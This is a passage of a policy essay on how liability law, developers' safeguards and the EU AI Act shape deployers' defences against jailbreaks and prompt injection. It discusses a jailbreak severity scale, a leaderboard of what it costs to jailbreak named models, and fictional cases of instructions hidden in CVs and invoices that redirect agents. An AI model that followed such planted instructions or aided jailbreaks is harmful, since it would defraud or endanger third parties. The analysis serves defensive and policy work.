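Lawmakers can also encourage investment by offering protection from lawsuits. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a defence against liability for data breaches if they maintain and follow a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Three of the six frameworks on its main list come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency that doesn't regulate companies.

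A fictional example shows the appeal of such a *safe harbour*. A company expects leaks to cost it €200,000 a year in legal claims, and a €50,000 security programme would prevent a tenth of the leaks. Without a safe harbour, the programme would save only €20,000, so the company doesn't buy it. With one, the programme would remove the whole €200,000 in claims, so the company does. But the programme would save the company just as much if it prevented no leaks at all, so whether a safe harbour reduces leaks depends on the standard a programme must meet to qualify.

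Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give another reason to shield compliant companies from liability. When courts make mistakes, even careful companies can't predict whether they will have to pay damages, so some will avoid activities that would benefit society. A safety standard set in advance reduces that uncertainty. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance should sometimes remove liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. A reduced penalty would leave a deployer with some reason to look for weaknesses that the standard misses.

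Choi (2024), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, doubts that NIST's frameworks can give courts a standard for reasonable security. They are voluntary guides to managing risk that set no concrete measurements or required outcomes and allow a wide range of practices. NIST takes the same approach in its framework for AI. Even if a company follows such a guide sincerely, a judge may have no clear way to decide whether its security was reasonable.

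Choi attributes this vagueness to NIST's history. From the 1960s the agency tried to write uniform federal standards for computing, which took three to five years each on average. It has since withdrawn nearly all of them, and between 1995 and Choi's paper it issued only seven new ones. The main success was encryption, which Choi thinks succeeded because the task was narrow. Choi concludes that there may be no single standard of reasonable care for software, and that lawmakers who write NIST's frameworks into law are in effect letting companies govern themselves.

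Choi also cites a more optimistic legal scholar, William McGeveran, who sees broad agreement among experts on the core elements of data security. Both views could be right if experts agree on the basics but disagree about the rest. In that case, a liability shield would work best when tied to a few specific controls, such as limits on which records a system can access. Ohio's law covers only data breaches, so it would not protect a deployer from a claim over a defamatory answer.

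Anderson proposed leaving security standards to insurers, who lose money if the controls they require don't keep claims down. Insurers therefore have a reason to care whether a control works, which people who write checklists may lack. But insurers pay only for claims, so they too would have little reason to worry about victims who never sue.

### Whether more spending reaches the worst attacks

A company can spend more on security without choosing the right defences, as the British banks' security modules show. It may also still neglect an attack, such as the hijacked agent in the diversion view's worked example, if the control against it costs the deployer more than it saves.

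The investment view can hold even if deployers spend some of their security effort poorly. Suppose a deployer with no legal worries would spend 20 hours a month on security, all of them on the most harmful attacks. Under legal pressure it spends 100 hours, many of them on paperwork. The pressure still reduces harm if more than 20 of those hours are as useful as the original ones. The dispute therefore depends on how much deployers would do without the law and how much of the extra work is useful. Neither Shavell's theory nor Anderson's bank example includes those figures for companies using AI.

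Defenders of the investment view can reply that much of the extra work helps whatever its motive, because some controls protect against many attacks. The limit on order look-ups that reassures Pellow's lawyer also limits what an attacker could steal with a hidden instruction. A cap on refunds works whether the attacker is a customer or the author of a poisoned web page, and logs help investigators even if the company keeps them only to satisfy an auditor.

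Logs can also make liability work better by helping victims prove whose system was involved. In Shavell's terms, this raises q, the chance that a harmful attack leads to a claim. In the table above, both companies would choose the ideal level of care if q rose from one in four to certainty. A deployer worried about lawsuits might prefer not to keep such records, which is a good reason to require them by law.

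This reply is strong for leaks and unauthorised actions, where an attacker needs the deployer's data or tools, but much weaker for crimes that need only text the model writes. Even if Pellow restricted every database and payment tool, the assistant could still write persuasive letters to pensioners. Logging might help the police afterwards, but whether the assistant writes the letters depends heavily on how its developer trained the model.

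## The view that model developers should handle the gravest jailbreaks

On the upstream view, Pellow's engineers shouldn't spend much time on an attacker who wants a furniture shop's assistant to help make a chemical weapon. The company that trained the model can block such requests for all its customers at once, whereas Pellow can block them only on its own website, and the attacker can move to another shop that uses the same model.

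This conclusion follows from ranking attacks by harm, because the ranking depends partly on how much the deployer can change. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a chatbot helps someone carry out an attack that does €10bn of damage, so the expected harm is €10m a year. If one such attacker in 10,000 would try Pellow's assistant and give up when blocked, a perfect filter at Pellow would prevent €1,000 of expected harm a year. A change to the model that stopped one attacker in ten would prevent €1m. A refund cap that prevented €5,000 in stolen refunds would also prevent more harm than Pellow's filter, even though a stolen refund is trivial next to a chemical attack. The figures are invented, but the developer's advantage over Pellow depends only on the share of attackers that each can stop.

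Developers also know more about the danger. Pellow employs nobody who can tell a dangerous chemistry question from a student's homework. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the steps developers take. They identify the gravest risks, decide how capable a model must be before it could enable serious harm, test their models against those thresholds, and add safeguards when a model reaches one. Every member's framework covers advanced cyberattacks, and the EU AI Act requires some of this work for the most capable models.

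Deployers get these safeguards without asking. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

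That caution burdens customers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, though it still barred some work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Before the change, a deployer that served biology teachers faced those blocks whether or not any of its users was dangerous. Like the regulator in Shavell's model, the developer sets a single standard for companies whose risks differ.

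If model developers should handle the gravest jailbreaks, legal duties are an adequate guide for deployers. Those duties mostly concern customers' records, the company's statements and its payments, all of which Pellow controls, rather than chemistry, which it knows nothing about.

### Grading jailbreaks by what attackers gain

A developer that takes responsibility for the gravest jailbreaks needs a way to recognise them. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale uses four factors to place a jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

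| Factor | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond tools they already have? | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
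| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

An assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is. Otherwise the assessor can't lower the provisional level but can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

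One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic would rate this jailbreak CJS-0 today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw, but more severe in December 2021, when the flaw became public and Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example that Anthropic rates CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack.

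A lawyer would grade these cases differently, because a jailbreak's CJS level doesn't depend on whether a victim could sue or on the size of any fine. Negligence law can treat Log4Shell more seriously than the CJS does, since a court will more readily fault a company for missing a well-known danger. Of Pellow's five attacks, the leaked address and the slur on a rival would get no rating, because the scale covers only help with cyberattacks.

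The scale is also only a rough guide to harm, because it measures what attackers gain rather than what victims lose. It adds separate scores together, so a well-known jailbreak with a modest capability gain could reach the same level as an obscure but far more powerful one, unless an assessor intervenes.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against repeating the software industry's experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies have used CVSS for nearly two decades to decide what to fix first. The newsletter cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random, and the US government's cybersecurity agency has since dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines. The newsletter also argues that people are unlikely to trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models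 it grades. Developers have kept control so far. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic drafted its scale after a dispute over one jailbreak took two of its models offline. It had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and it went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government.

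On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. CNAS calls this the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model, and reports that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled access for everyone.

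The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The administration said it had come from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it narrow and complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, collected outside experts' reactions. One was Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her. She concluded that the model had only found flaws in code, fixed them and tested the fixes, which is work that defenders need every day.

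Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak added no capability and would be CJS-0. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and drafted the scale after the order, so it is not a neutral judge. CNAS also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

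The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time.

Deployers that had done nothing wrong lost the model with almost no warning. Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time, and a script Willison was running recorded that he lost access at 9:59pm. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had no firm date for its return even when Anthropic restored its own service. Foreign organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence waited longer than American ones, some of which regained access after the government approved it on 26 June.

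Most deployers probably lost little, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have been much more disruptive. After the suspension ended, the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Such controls would reduce legal exposure but would not stop jailbreaks.

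A drawback of the upstream view is therefore that a dispute about one developer's safeguards can interrupt service to all its customers at once. Pellow couldn't have prevented the suspension with better security, only prepared for it by keeping a second model ready.

### What it costs to break each model

The division of labour also depends on developers handling the gravest jailbreaks, and some do this much better than others. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. The requests were for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, or cyberattacks.

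Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas. Models sometimes appear to comply without revealing anything dangerous, so the team did not count apparent compliance alone as success. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that a response had to actually comply, address the attacker's goal and cover specific points needed to achieve it.

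| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one area. Newer models weren't always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many in the other four areas.

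The dollar figures measure the cost of searching for jailbreaks with FAR.AI's own tools, not what a criminal would pay for one. For the two strongest models, they are statistical estimates of the least an attacker would have to spend, and they are weak evidence about attackers who use other methods. Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, but CNAS reports that the AI Security Institute had found one in April after six hours of testing.

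FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest of the advanced models within reach, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. The same reasoning excused Pellow from filtering requests about chemical weapons. A developer could likewise argue that its own safeguards achieve little while Grok is available. But a handful of developers can agree on a common standard far more easily than thousands of deployers can, and FAR.AI says that defences that some developers already use would fix every weakness it found.

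Google and OpenAI have released newer models since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the chemical weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Because these rates are per attempt, they don't show whether either model would do better on FAR.AI's test.

### How developers learn about jailbreaks

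A developer can fix a jailbreak for everyone only if it knows the jailbreak exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers often won't hear about jailbreaks. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders any concrete way to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

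OpenAI and Anthropic run *bug bounty* programmes that pay researchers for reporting jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, which can prevent them from warning governments or other developers whose models have the same weakness. Each company also judges severity by its own unpublished criteria, although it can protect its reputation by calling a jailbreak minor.

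Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing, but it is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers and eventually publish the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the export-control order rather than to a difference in danger.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability makes matters worse, because a record that a developer knew about a jailbreak could help a plaintiff prove negligence. American companies keep breach investigations confidential for a similar reason. If the suspicion is right, moving responsibility to developers also moves the diversion problem to them. But the evidence is indirect. SpaceXAI's silence could equally result from a small or disorganised safety team. Google says it doesn't run such a programme because fixing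 jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected developer at once and allow publication after a fixed period. Software security has had something similar since 1988. Both have a stake, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, but this work is also how they know the system's faults. Currently, a deployer that leaves the gravest jailbreaks to its supplier may have no way to find out how many remain unfixed.

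### Tools, permissions and the choice of model

Developers can't judge how dangerous an action is without knowing what a deployer has connected to the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a completely different event in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Anthropic's scale doesn't account for which data a particular deployer's agent can reach or what it can do without approval. The newsletter predicts that most organisations will skip this part of the assessment, as they did with CVSS.

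The developer can't protect Pellow against stolen refunds. A classifier trained to recognise weapons and malware won't flag a €5,000 refund, because shops issue refunds all the time. Only Pellow knows whether the customer bought anything, so Pellow has to set the limit. Its lawyer nevertheless ranked stolen refunds below the leaked address and the slur. Even if developers handle weapons perfectly, a deployer that prioritises legal exposure can still neglect a serious attack that only it can prevent.

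Some deployers also give their agents tools that could help with the gravest attacks, such as the ability to order biological materials for a laboratory or break into networks for a security company. If the deployer gives such an agent too much freedom, an attacker gains a capability that no other chatbot offers.

Deployers also choose which model to use. A company that picked Grok 4.5 over Fable 5 in July 2026 was choosing safeguards that FAR.AI could break for less than a hundredth of what it cost to break Fable 5's. Buyers now have more information. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a public index in December of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst in Gray Swan's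 tests. A deployer that runs such a model on its own computers also takes over work from the developer, who can't monitor the deployer's users or add a classifier later.

Both companies may overlook other harms. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, though separate classifiers block some of what they leave out. The letters to pensioners are therefore outside the developer's severity scale, and they also come last on the list that Pellow's lawyer drew up. Unless the developer's other safeguards catch them, neither company has a strong reason to look for them.

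## What the EU AI Act asks of deployers when models are attacked

The EU AI Act gives Pellow little reason to look for those letters. Fines under the Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but most of the Act's security duties depend on what a company uses AI for, and it does not heavily regulate answering shoppers' questions. None of the five attacks on Pellow's assistant would put Pellow in breach of a duty under the Act to keep the system secure.

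The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, postponing some rules and adding others. The Act covers deployers in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if anyone uses their systems' output in the EU.

The European Commission describes four categories of AI system, graded by risk. The Act bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for *high-risk systems*, requires disclosure that certain other systems are AI, and imposes few obligations on the rest. The requirements for high-risk systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Developers of general-purpose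 models, such as the one Pellow buys, have separate duties.

Deployers must all take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since the amendments they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. Training might help an employee notice that an agent is behaving strangely, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do.

### Who has to make a high-risk system secure

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality among the threats that technical defences must cover where appropriate. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting this requirement, so a company that buys a finished CV-screening system doesn't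 have to show that the system resists attack.

The article does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injections. Its wording fits an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV well, because the applicant is an outsider whose crafted input produces a mistaken score. It is less clear whether the wording covers a recruiter's employee who has permission to use the system and jailbreaks it to reveal confidential files. The provider's lawyer could argue that an authorised user is not an unauthorised third party. A regulator could reply that the employee was not authorised to break the safeguards.

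*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. It interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. That interpretation fits an attack that makes a system misjudge a candidate. It fits a jailbreak less well, because a system that is tricked into writing a fluent fraudulent letter is performing well.

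Article 15 doesn't set a maximum rate of successful attacks or an order for addressing them. Defences must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the provider must still decide what its engineers work on next. The amendments clarify that a system also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that law's essential ones. This spares the provider a second assessment, but the benefit to the public depends on whether the Cyber Resilience Act assessment covers attacks specific to AI.

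### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

Article 26 sets out deployers' duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, part of a legal reference for education technology companies, reproduces the article in full. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

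Suppose a recruiter notices that its system keeps giving top scores to unqualified applicants. The people overseeing the system should be able to overrule it, and the logs may show that the CVs contained hidden instructions. The recruiter may then have to suspend the system. Most of these duties would help regardless of the attacker's method.

However, none of these duties directly requires the recruiter to test the system against attacks, filter its inputs or limit its access to other software. A deployer must ensure that the input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative", but that wording is better suited to preventing unfair decisions than to catching a malicious CV. The recruiter also doesn't control what applicants write.

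The provider's instructions can fill this gap. If they tell deployers to keep the system away from payroll records, a recruiter that connects the two breaches Article 26. If they don't mention permissions, the article imposes no such limit. Providers therefore have considerable influence over their customers' security, and a reason to write long instructions that shift blame to those customers.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They have to identify which groups of people the system could affect, what harms those people might suffer, and how the deployer would respond. Of the Act's requirements, this comes closest to making deployers account for other people's losses. But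 the assessment describes the system's use for its intended purpose, and a deployer could complete it without considering what an attacker might do.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Many businesses that call themselves deployers are also providers, because the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that build systems for their own use, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Pellow bought a model but built the assistant around it, so Pellow is probably the provider of the assistant, while the model's developer remains the provider of the model.

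This matters little while the assistant only serves shoppers. But if Pellow uses it to sort job applications, the assistant becomes a high-risk system, and Pellow has to meet Article 15 as well as Article 26. Article 25 applies the same rule to a company that repurposes someone else's finished system for a high-risk use. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

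Under the amendments, the original provider must then help the new one by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. Companies need this information to defend a system, and customers currently struggle to get it about jailbreaks. But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms, and a customer that ignores that sentence takes on a provider's obligations with little information. A separate rule requires providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and access the providers need, though a supplier that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign.

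Article 25 should not discourage deployers from adding protections. A change counts as substantial only if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A cap on payments would rarely have either effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that fine-tune a general-purpose model become its provider, with the duties that brings, only in exceptional cases.

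### Jailbreaks that produce sexual images

After public anger over "nudification" apps, lawmakers added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider violates the bans if it offers a system for making such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and its design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes. Under the introduction to the EU regulation, providers must consider foreseeable ways of getting around the safeguards, which include many jailbreaks. The possible measures listed there include refusal training, filters and misuse detection. These measures don't have to stop every attempt, but they must match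 the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. When someone observes or reports misuse, the provider has to correct it.

A deployer violates the bans only if it uses a system *for the purpose* of making the material. Suppose a travel agency buys a tool that puts customers' photographs into holiday scenes, and a customer jailbreaks it to undress a colleague. The agency has not broken the bans, even if the tool's provider neglected its safeguards, because the agency's purpose was to sell holidays. The regulation's introduction also excludes accidental output. The customer isn't a deployer under the Act if they were acting privately, though they may have committed a crime.

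An agency that builds a tool on an image model and offers it under its own name is the tool's provider, and it needs its own adequate safeguards even though it didn't train the model. An agency's lawyer would therefore have to know who built a tool before deciding how urgent a jailbreak is.

Here, legal exposure largely follows harm. The bans target a serious harm rather than a particular technique, and put the burden on the company best placed to prevent it. They don't cover a deployer that learns customers keep abusing a tool it bought and does nothing, because its own purpose is still innocent. The Commission may say more about such cases in its guidelines. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that consultation on the draft is open until 8 January 2027.

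### Duties of the most advanced models' developers

The Act follows the upstream view for the most serious jailbreaks. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing.

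*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developers of these models to test them by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Developers must also secure the models and the computers they run on. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Deployers have no equivalent duty, so Pellow can legally leave the risk of chemical weapons to its supplier.

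The Act's definition of systemic risk fits ordinary crimes less well. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models and able to spread at scale. Weaker models can also write a persuasive letter to a pensioner, so this kind of fraud doesn't depend on advanced capabilities. Like Anthropic's severity scale, the definition reflects what a model adds to an attacker's abilities. A developer could still decide that mass-produced fraud endangers society as a whole, but that conclusion isn't obvious from the Act.

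### Reporting serious incidents

The Act comes closest to measuring harm in its definition of a *serious incident*. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

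The Act's definition of a serious incident covers losses to outsiders as well as customers, whether the cause was a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a simple fault. But it combines legal and practical measures of harm. Read literally, it includes any breach of an obligation protecting fundamental rights, however small the consequences, so a leaked address might count. Harm to property has to be serious, which excludes a small theft.

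The deployer of a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must also report it. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a general deadline of 15 days after either company learns of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

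Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, as the European Commission (2025) makes clear in draft guidance. If an ordinary office agent empties a stranger's bank account, neither the deployer nor the agent's provider has to report it under that article. The developer of the underlying model may have to report it under Article 55, but only if it finds out. The authorities are therefore likely to receive better records of attacks on high-risk systems such as hiring tools than of attacks on office agents, regardless of which attacks do more damage.

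*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027.

### Fines compared with harm

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets out the maximum fines in Article 99. A company can pay up to €35m or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15m or 3% for breaching most other duties, including a deployer's duties under Article 26. Giving the authorities misleading information can cost €7.5m or 1%. The higher figure is the limit for a large company and the lower one for a small or medium-sized company. A company with a turnover of €2bn could therefore pay €60m for breaching Article 26, while one with a turnover of €20m could pay no more than €600,000.

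The table shows how the Act treats different attacks. The table leaves out other laws, such as the privacy rules that cover leaks and the liability rules for defective products.

| What the attack achieves | Main duty | Who has the duty | Maximum fine for a large company | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images of a real person without consent, or child abuse material | Adequate safeguards, including against foreseeable jailbreaks | System provider | €35m or 7% | 2 December 2026 |
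| A manipulated hiring or credit decision | Resilience to attacks | System provider | €15m or 3% | 2 December 2027 |
| A manipulated hiring or credit decision | Oversight, monitoring, logs and reporting | Deployer | €15m or 3% | 2 December 2027 |
| A sabotaged AI safety component in a medical device | Resilience for the provider, oversight and monitoring for the deployer | Both | €15m or 3% | 2 August 2028 |
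| Help with a biological weapon from one of the most advanced models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Model developer | €15m or 3% | 2 August 2025 |
| An insult, leaked address or slur from a shop's chatbot | No security duty | Nobody | None | None |
| An ordinary office agent turned on outsiders | No security duty | Nobody | None | None |
| Letters for swindling pensioners | No security duty | Nobody | None | None |

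Exposure and harm roughly match in the upper part of the table. Sexual images can devastate the person they show, a manipulated credit system can keep people from getting loans, and a biological weapon could kill many thousands. In the bottom two rows, a serious attack can succeed even when everyone has met their duties under the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the disclosure rules in Article 50 have required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, although those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition. The maximum fine for breaching these rules is €15m or 3% of turnover. Pellow could therefore be fined heavily for failing to say that its assistant is a machine,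 but could not be fined under the Act for letting thieves use it to take refunds.

This supports the diversion view more in theory than in practice, because a notice that says "You are chatting with an AI" takes a few minutes to write and leaves plenty of time to fix the refund tool. Marking images and other content takes more work, but the companies that make the generating tools are responsible for much of it.

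When a company breaks a rule, the harm also affects the size of its fine. Authorities consider how many people the breach affected and how much damage they suffered, along with the company's security measures and its efforts to help the victims. A deployer of a high-risk system therefore has some reason to prioritize the most harmful attacks. But if the Act didn't require anyone to secure the office agent, failing to secure it isn't a breach, however many people an attack harms.

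### Ranking uses rather than attacks

Defenders of the Act can say that it already puts harm first. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, two of the three things a harm-driven deployer considers. It also imposes the heaviest duties where mistakes can deprive people of jobs or loans or damage their health. A company that concentrates on its high-risk systems may therefore be directing its effort where society most needs it.

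Ranking systems by use also has practical advantages. Attack techniques change monthly, while a system that screens job applicants today will probably still do so in five years. It is easier for an inspector to check what a system is used for than to determine which attacks would work on it. A bakery with a chatbot does not have to meet requirements meant for a bank. Article 15 requires only appropriate measures, which avoids the drawbacks of a fixed list of controls.

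The objection is that an attacker doesn't care what a system is for. A fictional accountancy firm, for example, has two AI systems. One only scores job applicants. The other handles office correspondence, and can read invoices, search client records and send emails. An instruction hidden in a CV gets one unqualified applicant an interview, but one hidden in an invoice makes the office agent tell 500 clients to pay their bills into a new account, and they lose €2m before anyone notices.

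From December 2027, the firm will have to assign competent people to oversee the system that scores applicants, keep six months of its logs and have a way to report serious incidents. The Act requires none of these for the office agent. If the firm has one engineer, the Act gives that engineer a reason to work first on the applicant-scoring system, even though it is less dangerous. Liability for the clients' losses under other laws might be a reason to start with the office agent instead.

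The strength of the defence depends on how the harm arises. When a hiring system rejects good candidates because its training data were biased, the harm comes from the system doing its intended job badly, so its purpose is a good guide to the danger. When an attacker takes control of a system, the damage depends more on what the system has permission to do. Yet the Act puts two office assistants in the same category even if only one can send money.

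Lawmakers could instead impose duties on any agent that can move money or contact outsiders without approval. Those duties would correspond more closely to the harm hijacking can cause, but they would also cover many ordinary products, and small companies would complain, with some justification, about the cost. A narrower version could require only logs and limits on permissions.

The claim that the Act diverts effort is still an inference from its text. The duties that would draw the accountancy firm's engineer towards the hiring system haven't started, so nobody can measure their effect yet. The firm may also protect both systems once it has trained people to oversee one system and bought software to keep its logs.

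### Later dates and missing standards

The duties for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the duties. These *harmonised standards* are specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow them, but those that do can presume they meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

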